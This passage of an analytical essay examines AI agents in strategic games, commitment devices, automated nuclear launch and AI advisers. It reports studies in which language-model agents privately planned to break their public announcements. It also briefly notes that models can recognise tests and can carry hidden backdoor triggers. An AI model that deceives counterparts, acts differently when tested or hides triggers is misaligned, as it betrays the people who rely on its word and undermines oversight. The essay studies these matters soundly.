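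Their argument makes it less surprising that two models used the word "madman", but leaves open whether the models understood when the tactic would help. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give an example of a model repeating history instead of reasoning. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model in a nuclear crisis could likewise bring up the madman theory because strategists in such stories talk about it.

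League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closest to repeating Payne's experiment. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they avoided war despite some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, but both sides still found a way out of the crisis. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

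They suspect that a game's goals matter more than the models' character. But they ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in two ways, leaving goals open and letting players write their own moves, so they can't tell which difference kept the games peaceful. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying only these two features. The result would also matter for the madman strategy, because a player with no objective to impose has no reason to make threats.

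Payne's models are now well out of date. *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out that Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 before either of the other two models came out. Researchers have since tested newer models in other simulated crises, mainly to measure how far they escalate.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a strategy game with a prompt that contained little beyond the rules. A race to launch nuclear weapons decided 78 percent of the matches played under the final version of the rules. *Age of LLM* attributes this largely to the rules, which let a player launch in secret, and doesn't regard it as a failure of deterrence. Models negotiated constantly but almost never trusted each other, and ultimatums were the only form of diplomacy that led to a win. Threats can therefore work between current models, at least occasionally, though an ultimatum doesn't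 require anyone to seem irrational.

Framing still has a large effect on how models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged them to think in terms of coercion, and an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. If a few sentences can change the behavior of newer models this way, a profile of a cunning and unpredictable premier could plausibly have shaped Gemini's play.

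A direct test would change the leader's profile and nothing else. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) does this with the language of the prompt. It gives nine models the same record of a crisis between Alpha and Beta and asks for their move in round 10. Since the models can't affect the earlier rounds, any difference in their answers must come from the language. The same method would work for the profile, with a fixed history in which Alpha has just had an accident. One group of models would read that their leader is unpredictable, another that he is cautious, and a third nothing about him. If models in the third group still planned to appear mad, and dropped the plan when told that Beta already knew about the accident, they would meet all three conditions for feigning.

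## Promises and binding commitments between AI agents

A human leader who threatens something ruinous can rarely bind himself to do it, so he may try to seem irrational enough to follow through. An AI agent may have less need to feign irrationality, because a programmer can write the threat into its code and let the other side read it. But an agent needs neither method if others believe its non-binding announcements, so it matters how credible those announcements are.

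### How often models break their word

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six classic games. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each member orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In another, the Tragedy of the Commons, each player takes up to five fish from a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. They did this for every possible combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five.

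On average, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6 percent of cases. The rate was 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B, 56.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.9 percent for GPT-5 and 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When the models could gain by breaking their word without hurting the group, they did so 73 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when their gain came at the group's expense.

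These rates reveal less about honesty than they seem to, because the researchers assigned the promises to the models, including some that no sensible player would make. An agent that ignored its own announcement and always made the best reply to everyone else's would break its word about half the time in a game with two options and about five times in six in a game with six. There were three games of each kind, so its overall rate would be roughly two thirds, close to GPT-5-mini's rate of 66.7 percent at every group size.

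The models' explanations fit this reading. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The models seem to have treated their announcements as irrelevant rather than planning to break them.

In a later study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each of the same games. In every round, each agent privately planned what to do and say, announced an action, heard the others' announcements and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The table shows how often agents broke their word in groups made up of a single model.

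| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar (going out is fun only if fewer than half go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (non-volunteers lose heavily if nobody volunteers) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods (contributions grow and everyone shares them) | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
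| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Whether a model kept its word depended as much on the game as on the model. Claude kept its word in all 1,000 of its decisions in Weakest Link, where misleading the others tends to hurt everyone, but broke it most of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

The agents had usually planned to break their word. When GPT-5.2 and Claude broke an announcement in the Diner's Dilemma, they had planned to do so in private at least 98 percent of the time. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned fewer than 5 percent of its broken announcements and mostly changed its plan after hearing from the other agents. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. That could help explain why these agents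 wrote openly about breaking their word, while those in the earlier study hardly mentioned it.

### Honest without being cooperative

The Diner's Dilemma shows that a broken promise isn't always selfish. An expensive dish gives a diner $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Choosing the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and $6 to the bill, but if five diners split the bill equally, the one who orders it pays only $1.20 of that. Each diner therefore does better by ordering the expensive dish, but if all five do, each ends up with $2 instead of the $3 they would get from five cheap dishes.

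The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes but ordered expensive ones, earning $2 each, while the Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, earning $2.99. Claude's agents all broke their promises in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second, because they began announcing the expensive dishes they were still ordering. In the Public Goods game, Claude became more honest and more cooperative. Its rate of broken promises fell from 100 to 8 percent over the ten rounds, and its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07.

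Llama's announcements resemble empty threats, since they were harsher than its actions. But announcing an expensive order can't work as a threat in this game, because the other players do best by ordering expensive dishes whatever Llama does.

The agents hid what they were going to do, as the haggling agents hid their price limits, but they didn't feign irrationality. The results suggest why an agent might want something stronger than a promise. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents gave each other an average trust rating of 1.17 out of 5.

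Models from different companies may also interpret the same announcement differently. A single Llama agent earned $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned $2.37, and $0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as cheap talk. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama agents playing only with each other ordered cheap dishes even though they had all announced expensive ones. And when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by $2.85.

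### Studies in which talk seems to help

Cheap talk looks more useful in two other studies. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each. In half the matches, each agent could send one sentence before every move. One of the games, Snowdrift, has the same payoffs as the game of Chicken used here.

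Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. With messages, they also settled on cooperation more often, and their average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round, depending on the game.

But Lorè and colleagues measured steadiness and did not check whether agents kept their promises. A driver who promised to swerve in every round and always drove on would count as perfectly steady. Much of the effect came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which switched moves almost every round when they had no messages. An opponent might have found this erratic, but the switching was mechanical and occurred even in a game where one move is always better. The content of the messages also accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with unrelated text in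 place of its partner's message, its expected switching still fell by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the real message.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game closer to a military crisis. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, and worst if the roles are reversed. Without messages, 65 percent of 80 games ended in war. When agents could post public messages, 42.5 percent of another 80 did. The rate fell from 75 to 30 percent for GPT-5 Mini and from 90 to 50 percent for Gemini, but only from 95 to 90 percent for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet never attacked in either version.

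The messages themselves are unlikely to have persuaded agents to keep the peace. When agents could send messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen one. Among pairs that got through the first period peacefully, 46 of 47 with messages and 28 of 29 without them stayed at peace to the end. The prospect of talking may have made the game seem worth continuing.

Some agents tried to commit themselves by making promises. One GPT-5 agent pledged never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", so that neither side would need to fear a surprise, but nothing bound it to keep this pledge.

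The four studies measured different things, so they mostly don't contradict each other. Being able to talk can make agents steadier or more peaceful even if their announcements are a poor guide to their next move. *When Agents Lie* compared agents' announcements with their actions but had no silent groups, so it can't show whether talking helped them. Lorè and colleagues and Chupilkin had silent groups but didn't measure how often agents kept their word. In Payne's simulated nuclear crisis, actions matched signals between half and three quarters of the time, so an opponent would be unwise to rely heavily on a threat from agents like these.

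### A contract that binds only the other driver

Agents could use contracts instead of relying on each other's word. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,535 short stories about risks from AI. Each story has the structure of a simple game, and 379 are versions of Chicken. The researchers asked a model to choose for each side and then combined the two answers.

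They also tested six models with an extra paragraph added to each story. In one version, the other party had signed a binding agreement to take the cooperative action. Across all the games, this raised the share of choices that were best for both sides together by only 3 percentage points, compared with 31 points for a recommendation from a trusted mediator.

In Chicken, the contracts raised the share of games ending in a crash from 6 percent to 38 percent. A message alone, saying that the other side intended to swerve, raised it to 26 percent.

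This happened because each model was told that the other driver had to swerve, but not that it had to swerve itself. Driving on against someone who is sure to swerve is worth 5 instead of 3, so both models often drove on and crashed. Real contracts would have made those crashes impossible by binding both drivers to swerve, which is the opposite of the commitment a driver makes by throwing out the steering wheel. The test therefore shows how models respond when told that an opponent has to yield, and they often exploit it.

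The models gave some weight to non-binding messages, which had more than half the effect of a contract. Cobben and colleagues didn't test whether models give way when the other driver has bound itself to drive on, which is the commitment a madman would want. Changing one sentence in the prompt would test this.

### Commitments that both sides accept

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, designed a commitment device that binds either all the agents or none. Each agent first proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, they all carry out their proposals; otherwise, they all choose freely.

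This solves the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both propose cooperation and commit to it. If either refuses, both are free to defect and each gets 1, so refusing lowers a player's payoff by 2. Committing carries no risk because nobody has to cooperate alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes stable and is the best stable outcome for both players.

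They then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make proposals, decide when to commit, and act when there was no agreement. The agents learned to consider how their proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit. They earned more than agents trained by several other methods, often by making joint commitments. The simulation enforced every agreement, but real agents would need a court, a deposit or some technical means to enforce theirs.

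This device is of little use for threats. In Chicken, if A and B don't agree on a plan, they may choose at random, each driving on two thirds of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between driving on and swerving. Each then expects a payoff of about 1.67, and they crash 44 percent of the time. B would refuse a plan in which A drives on and B swerves, because that is worth only 1 to B. But both would accept a plan in which both swerve, which is worth 3 to each.

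### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name "program equilibrium" to a different approach. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. In Chicken, a player could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, swerve. Otherwise, drive on.*

If both players submit this program, both swerve and get 3. A player who submits any other program faces an opponent who drives on, and gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. The threat to drive on is credible because the code contains no way to back down.

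Agents can also use readable code to coerce each other. In a game of chicken, if A submits a program that always drives straight, B's best reply is to swerve. A doesn't need to seem angry or confused, because B can see from the code that A won't swerve.

Feigning irrationality is much harder when the other side can read an agent's code, because feigning depends on hiding how the agent really decides. Suppose a buying agent insists that it can't pay more than $500 but is programmed to accept $600 after five refusals. A seller who sees only its messages can't distinguish it from an agent with a real limit. A seller who reads the code will refuse five times and collect $600. Similarly, someone who reads the code of an agent that sends furious messages could see that it is calculating calmly. If an agent's code really does ignore the consequences, its threats are credible, but it isn't feigning.

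This works only if the reader knows that the published code is the code being run, and that the owner can't change or override it later. These are Slantchev's conditions that a commitment be observable and irreversible. The kind of secure hardware Schlegel and Sun describe could help prove which program is running. Irreversibility is harder to achieve, because a company can usually switch off its own agent. A seller faced with an unbending purchasing agent might phone the company and ask it to overrule the agent.

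Programs written separately may also fail to work together. If two companies' versions of the Chicken program differ by a single space, neither will recognise the other and the cars will crash. Zhu and colleagues say they prefer their own method because of such incompatibilities and because revealing source code is impractical. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program for the prisoner's dilemma in 2019. It usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response, so the two programs don't have to match. It also has a small chance of cooperating straight away, which prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

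### What inspection can't show about a neural network

The agents in most of these experiments are language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, rather than a short program with readable rules. The same code can run a stubborn model or a flexible one. An owner could publish the weights and prove that the agent uses them, but nobody can yet inspect the weights and confirm that the agent will never pay more than $500.

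A seller could instead test a copy of the model in thousands of practice negotiations. This could uncover a common bluff, but it can't rule out different behaviour in a situation nobody tried. The model might also recognise a test and behave differently. An owner could train it to give way on hearing a secret phrase. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger that no practical amount of testing will find. For some simple kinds of network, even someone who can inspect all the weights can't find it.

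If agents with real limits can prove them, others will begin to doubt agents that offer no proof. A bluffing agent could still claim that its owner keeps the code secret for commercial reasons, and many honest agents would have the same excuse.

A more practical solution is to put the neural network inside a simple program. The model can output anything, but a few lines of ordinary code block any bid over $500. The seller needs to inspect only those lines and make sure the agent can't get around them.

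Binding an agent to refuse something is easier than binding it to carry out a threat. A program can easily check whether a bid exceeds $500. To punish a country for refusing a demand, it would first have to recognise the refusal, which may require the judgement of a person or another neural network. Automatic nuclear launch is the most dangerous example of this problem.

### When both drivers can bind themselves

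Throwing out the steering wheel works if only one driver does it. Suppose both drivers can lock their steering wheels before the race and must decide at the same time. If only A locks, B sees this and swerves. If both lock, they crash. If neither does, they choose at random as before, and each has an expected payoff of 5/3.

| | B locks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A locks | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 5 | 5/3, 5/3 |

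Let *b* be the probability that B locks. Locking is worth 5(1 − *b*) to A on average. Waiting is worth 1*b* + (5/3)(1 − *b*), which simplifies to 5/3 − (2/3)*b*. The two are equally good when

5 − 5*b* = 5/3 − (2/3)*b*,

which gives (13/3)*b* = 10/3, so *b* = 10/13. The game is the same for both drivers, so each locks about 77 percent of the time.

Each driver's expected payoff then falls from 1.67 to 5 × 3/13 = 15/13, about 1.15. Both lock and crash with probability (10/13)² = 100/169, about 59 percent. Neither locks with probability (3/13)² = 9/169, and in that case they crash four times in nine, which adds 4/169. The total risk of a crash is 104/169, about 62 percent, compared with 44 percent when nobody can lock.

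A lock is worth 5 to the only driver who has one, but both drivers are worse off when both have one. In other stable outcomes, one driver always locks and the other always waits, so they never crash. But the drivers would need a way to settle who locks. Acting first would settle it if the other driver had time to notice, but two software agents might both bind themselves within milliseconds, before either can read what the other has done.

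How much the locks increase the risk depends on what the drivers would do without them. If both would swerve when neither has locked, the bottom right cell becomes 3, 3 and the table matches the original game of Chicken. Each driver then locks two thirds of the time, and the risk of a crash rises from zero to 44 percent. This case may be closer to how current models behave, since the six models in GT-HARMBENCH crashed in only 6 percent of Chicken games before the researchers added contracts or messages.

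A worse crash makes both drivers more cautious but doesn't remove the problem. If a crash is worth −20 instead of 0, the same calculation gives a crash risk of about 0.8 percent without locks and 1.5 percent with them.

Once both drivers have locked their wheels, neither can swerve, even if both immediately regret it. One remedy is a lock that opens if the other driver has locked too. Each driver would then always lock, both locks would open, and the risk would return to 44 percent. But each lock would have to detect the other in time, and two companies that designed their locks separately might not make them compatible.

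## Nuclear threats backed by automatic launch

A government could commit itself to a nuclear threat by giving a computer control over when to launch its weapons. Its leader would not need to seem mad, because an attack would no longer depend on the leader's judgement. No government is known to have used such a system to force concessions from another. The evidence comes from Schelling's theory, a secret Soviet system built for a different purpose, and surveys about a hypothetical crisis.

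### Threats that leave something to chance

In Schelling's example, a climber frightens the partner roped to him by moving closer to the cliff edge, without deciding to jump. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the threatener creates a danger but doesn't fully control whether disaster follows. Between nuclear powers, the danger could come from a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstanding.

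Schelling's purest example was a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a small, known probability of starting total war. The owner shows the enemy that the box will keep running until the enemy meets the owner's demands, and that the owner can't stop it.

A madman strategy works only if the target thinks the leader might choose war. The automatic-launch box works even if everyone knows its owner is sane, but the danger is real and the owner shares it. A day without a launch doesn't discredit the threat, just as surviving one turn at Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safer. Nixon's ultimatum to North Vietnam, by contrast, lost its force once he let the deadline pass without attacking.

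In theory, a doomsday device always launches if the target crosses a line and never launches otherwise. Schelling's analysis shows why this can be a worse threat than one that leaves war to chance, even though it sounds stronger. Suppose defying the threat is worth 1 to the target if no war follows and −99 if one does, while complying is worth 0. If defiance triggers war with probability *p*, defying is worth (1 − *p*) − 99*p* = 1 − 100*p* on average. The target should therefore comply once *p* exceeds 1 percent.

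The threatener gets 1 if the target complies and −99 if there is a war. Schelling assumed that a device more likely to respond to defiance is also more likely to go off by mistake, like a fierce watchdog that sometimes bites innocent visitors. If the chance of a mistake before the target can comply is a tenth of *p*, the chance that the device responds to defiance, the threat is worth 1 − 10*p* to the threatener. That is 0.8 when *p* is 2 percent, zero at 10 percent, and −9 at 100 percent. A device that is certain to respond is worth having here only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 percent.

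The danger grows the longer the enemy holds out. If the box has a 1 percent chance of starting a war each week, the total risk over ten weeks is about 9.6 percent. Schelling thought a more automatic box might be safer in this respect, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the crisis to see whether the owner would back down.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built something closer to the doomsday device. Its engineers devised Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, in the 1970s so that Soviet missiles could retaliate even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to explain how it worked:

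1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sent a radio bunker part of the codes needed to launch missiles. The bunker could then act without further orders.
2. Instruments watched for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
3. If they detected both, the equipment composed a launch order and sent it to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
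4. These rockets flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmitted signals that fired the missiles directly, bypassing the local crews.

Senior officers had to activate Perimeter, but accounts differ on how much choice people had after that. According to Blair, a small team in the bunker only carried out mechanical procedures. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers who had to launch the rockets themselves, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mentions a single man with a button. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who knew the system well. Asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." If an officer really had that choice, Perimeter transferred the launch decision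 to another person rather than automating it.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly frighten anyone. In November 1984, American intelligence tracked two missiles the Soviets fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair explains that the first missile was relaying Perimeter's launch order to the second. Even in 2009, when Thompson told former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

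In a passage of Thompson's article quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another insider say that Perimeter's purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who trusts the system to retaliate can wait, rather than launch at the first warning for fear of losing the ability to strike back. Perimeter's builders may have exaggerated this benign purpose, but it fits the system's secrecy better than a plan to intimidate the United States does.

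Perimeter is therefore weak evidence about coercion, because it backed a threat to avenge a nuclear attack, which is fairly believable even without a machine. A threat to start a nuclear war over someone else's territory is much harder to believe.

### An imaginary invasion of Estonia

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation would make that harder threat more effective. They surveyed two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia under Vladimir Putin invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia and Britain both belong to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another.

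Participants read up to three versions of Putin's warning:

- In the ambiguous version, he warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, without mentioning nuclear weapons.
- In the human-controlled version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order.
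- In the automated version, he made the same threat and announced that an AI system would carry it out if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on.

The researchers then measured the threat's credibility by asking for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO struck. They measured its effectiveness by asking, on a seven-point scale, whether Britain should join the strikes anyway. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO held back. In the first public survey, the automated version stated that a computer would make the final decision, and the human-controlled version stated that Putin would. The researchers dropped both statements from the later surveys because a real system might allow a human to override it.

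The next table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit nuclear threats each person read | One | One | Both |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
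| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | 9 points higher |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The effect on credibility in the first survey was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). The share of people strongly opposed to joining the strikes also rose, from 10.9 to 20 percent. But 42 to 47 percent of the public still supported the strikes after an explicit nuclear threat.

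The result for MPs rests on far fewer people: nine percentage points of 117 is about ten MPs. On the full seven-point scale, automation raised opposition to the strikes by only 0.18 points, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. That implies plausible effects from roughly zero to a little under 0.4 points.

Automation's share of the effect also depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, moving from the ambiguous threat to the automated one raised MPs' opposition by 0.56 points, of which mentioning nuclear weapons accounted for 0.39. When the researchers counted only whether MPs supported the strikes, the total shift was 13.3 percentage points, of which automation accounted for about 9.

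### Why would a machine make people back down?

MPs thought Russia was almost equally likely to carry out either explicit threat, but they were more willing to give in to the automated one.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Human-controlled nuclear threat | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to joining the strikes (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
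| Chance of accidental use if NATO holds back | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. Or they may have expected a worse war, fearing that a machine would be harder to stop once started. The survey would have missed this fear because it asked about the use of "at least one" nuclear weapon.

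A target also needs a reason to think that giving in will make it safer, as in McManus's argument that a madman's promises fail. MPs thought holding back would lower the risk of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points under human control (from 38.5% to 26.3%) and by about 11 under automation (from 39.1% to 28.2%). In the first public survey, automation raised the perceived risk by similar amounts whether NATO struck or held back. Judging by these answers, automation made the situation more frightening but did not make a concession any more useful for reducing the risk.

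Respondents may not have compared the two risks this way. They may also have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, which would give them a reason to concede quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of accidents might help the threatener for this reason, but they didn't ask respondents what they expected to happen to the system after NATO backed down.

### The price of the threat

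The researchers had expected automated threats to provoke the target into arming itself. Compared with the ambiguous warning, explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour a significant rise in military spending and show less support for nuclear disarmament. But automated threats didn't have significantly larger effects than human-controlled ones. The journal version of the study, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), points out that any nuclear threat pushed the answers close to the end of the scale, leaving little room for automation to add to the effect. The MPs' survey didn't include these questions.

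Automating a nuclear threat therefore seems to provoke little extra rearmament if the leader was going to threaten nuclear war anyway, but it gives the target a reason to rearm if the leader would otherwise have stayed vague. A leader in a crisis might accept that rearmament because it takes years, while a concession could come within days.

Accidents could do much more harm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. The system in the survey would have had no person to make that judgment. It would also have reacted to the deployment of strike aircraft, even though both sides' aircraft would probably be flying during a war. RAND lists a false alarm from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war with Russia, and Perimeter, unlike the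 system in the survey, needs signs of a nuclear explosion.

A target that believes in such a machine might not concede. It could instead try to destroy the sensors or launch sites, or automate its own forces, which would leave neither side able to back down. The surveys measured only support for Britain joining conventional strikes, so they can't show how often a believed threat would provoke one of these responses.

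### Who would believe the machine exists?

Respondents didn't have to decide whether Putin was telling the truth because, in the scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed his claim. A real government would find such a claim much harder to verify. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that states are unlikely to share their launch software, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. It also notes that if automated threats work, leaders have a reason to claim systems they don't have. Such a claim would be a bluff about equipment rather than feigned irrationality.

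The target would also want to know whether Putin could switch the machine off. If he could cancel a launch as NATO's aircraft take off, the target would again have to judge whether he would choose war. Only the first survey told people that the computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two left open the possibility of an override, and in the second survey the effect on the public's willingness to back down was no longer clear. The change in wording may explain this, but the results of the first two surveys could also have differed by chance.

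Even a doubtful claim can have some effect. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the machine exists and is certain to launch, and a 2 percent chance of a Russian launch otherwise. The overall chance of a launch is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 11.8 percent, which would be enough to make a driver swerve in the version of Chicken where a crash is worth −20. But if such claims won concessions, more leaders would make them, and targets would learn to discount them, as they discount displays of madness in Acharya and Grillo's model.

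A government could make a claim more believable by demonstrating the system, as the Soviets did without explaining what they were testing, or by staking its reputation on a public announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a claim to be more believable if the leader is losing a war or distrusts his own army. Russia's stated approach would make such a claim less believable. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russian doctrine treats AI in command systems mainly as support for human decisions.

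The leader's apparent tolerance of risk also matters, even when a machine controls the launch. Giving a computer the power to start a nuclear war over Estonia would be extremely reckless. A target that thinks Putin too sensible to launch may also think him too sensible to turn on a machine that would do it for him. He might therefore have to seem slightly mad to convince anyone that he had built it.

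### Pledges to keep humans in control

Schwartz and Horowitz's later publications report the same experiments and don't test whether people would believe an unverified claim. In August 2026 they called the effects meaningful but "modest", and stressed that many MPs and members of the public didn't change their views. They argue that no country should automate nuclear launch, but that governments should prepare for an adversary that does.

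The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Russia, the only country with a known history of semi-automatic launch, has not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human role in nuclear decisions. But the agreement with China is informal, and a later US government could change the law.

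A pledge makes automated threats harder to use, because a leader who claimed to have handed over control would be admitting to breaking a promise. But it doesn't remove the risks that Schelling described. A country can promise that only a person will order a launch and still put its forces on an alert that could get out of control. AI can add to that danger without controlling any weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that using AI in warning and targeting could increase the risk of inadvertent escalation.

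Several groups want firmer rules. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty against automated launch, which each member would also write into its own law. They also propose sanctions against states that build such systems. In 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* called for a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Governments would struggle to check compliance, just as they would struggle to check Putin's claim, because a country that won't show its rivals its launch software can't prove whether a computer or a human controls its missiles.

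## AI advisers and the credibility of a leader's threats

Unlike a computer that controls a nuclear launch, an AI adviser leaves the decision with the leader, so the target still has to judge whether the leader would carry out the threat. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a leader's threats become more or less believable when the target knows the leader has an AI adviser. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making* points out that little research has explored how AI affects military decisions at all. Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, still calls the evidence limited, although the United States used AI decision-support systems in its war against Iran.

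An adviser could affect a madman strategy in four ways:

- It could recommend a threat, including one the leader doesn't mean to carry out.
- It could coach the leader in how to seem mad.
- It could spoil the act, if the target learns that the supposed madman is consulting a calculating machine.
- The target could use an AI of its own to profile the leader and see through the act.

### The nearest experiments

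*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes two crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. They did not know that Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in every round. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and decision-making. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them.

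In the first round each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly in kind or severity. By the third round Purple had struck Green's bases and early-warning radars and warned that it might use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. The groups still gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, but players who knew less about Purple's AI chose harsher conventional strikes.

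This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference to a nuclear threat. With about 15 people in each group, the game could reliably detect only a large effect. Both groups also believed that Purple had AI, so the game compared informed players with uninformed ones and did not test a rival who decided without AI.

Two experiments on ordinary bargaining come closer to isolating the effect of an AI adviser, although neither involves threats. Bahmani (2026), in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, had people negotiate a deal between a chip company and a phone maker. Some were falsely told beforehand that their counterpart had trained with AI bots and might have an AI coach. In the larger study, with 290 participants, the counterpart was a bot posing as a person, so its instructions were the same whatever the participants had heard.

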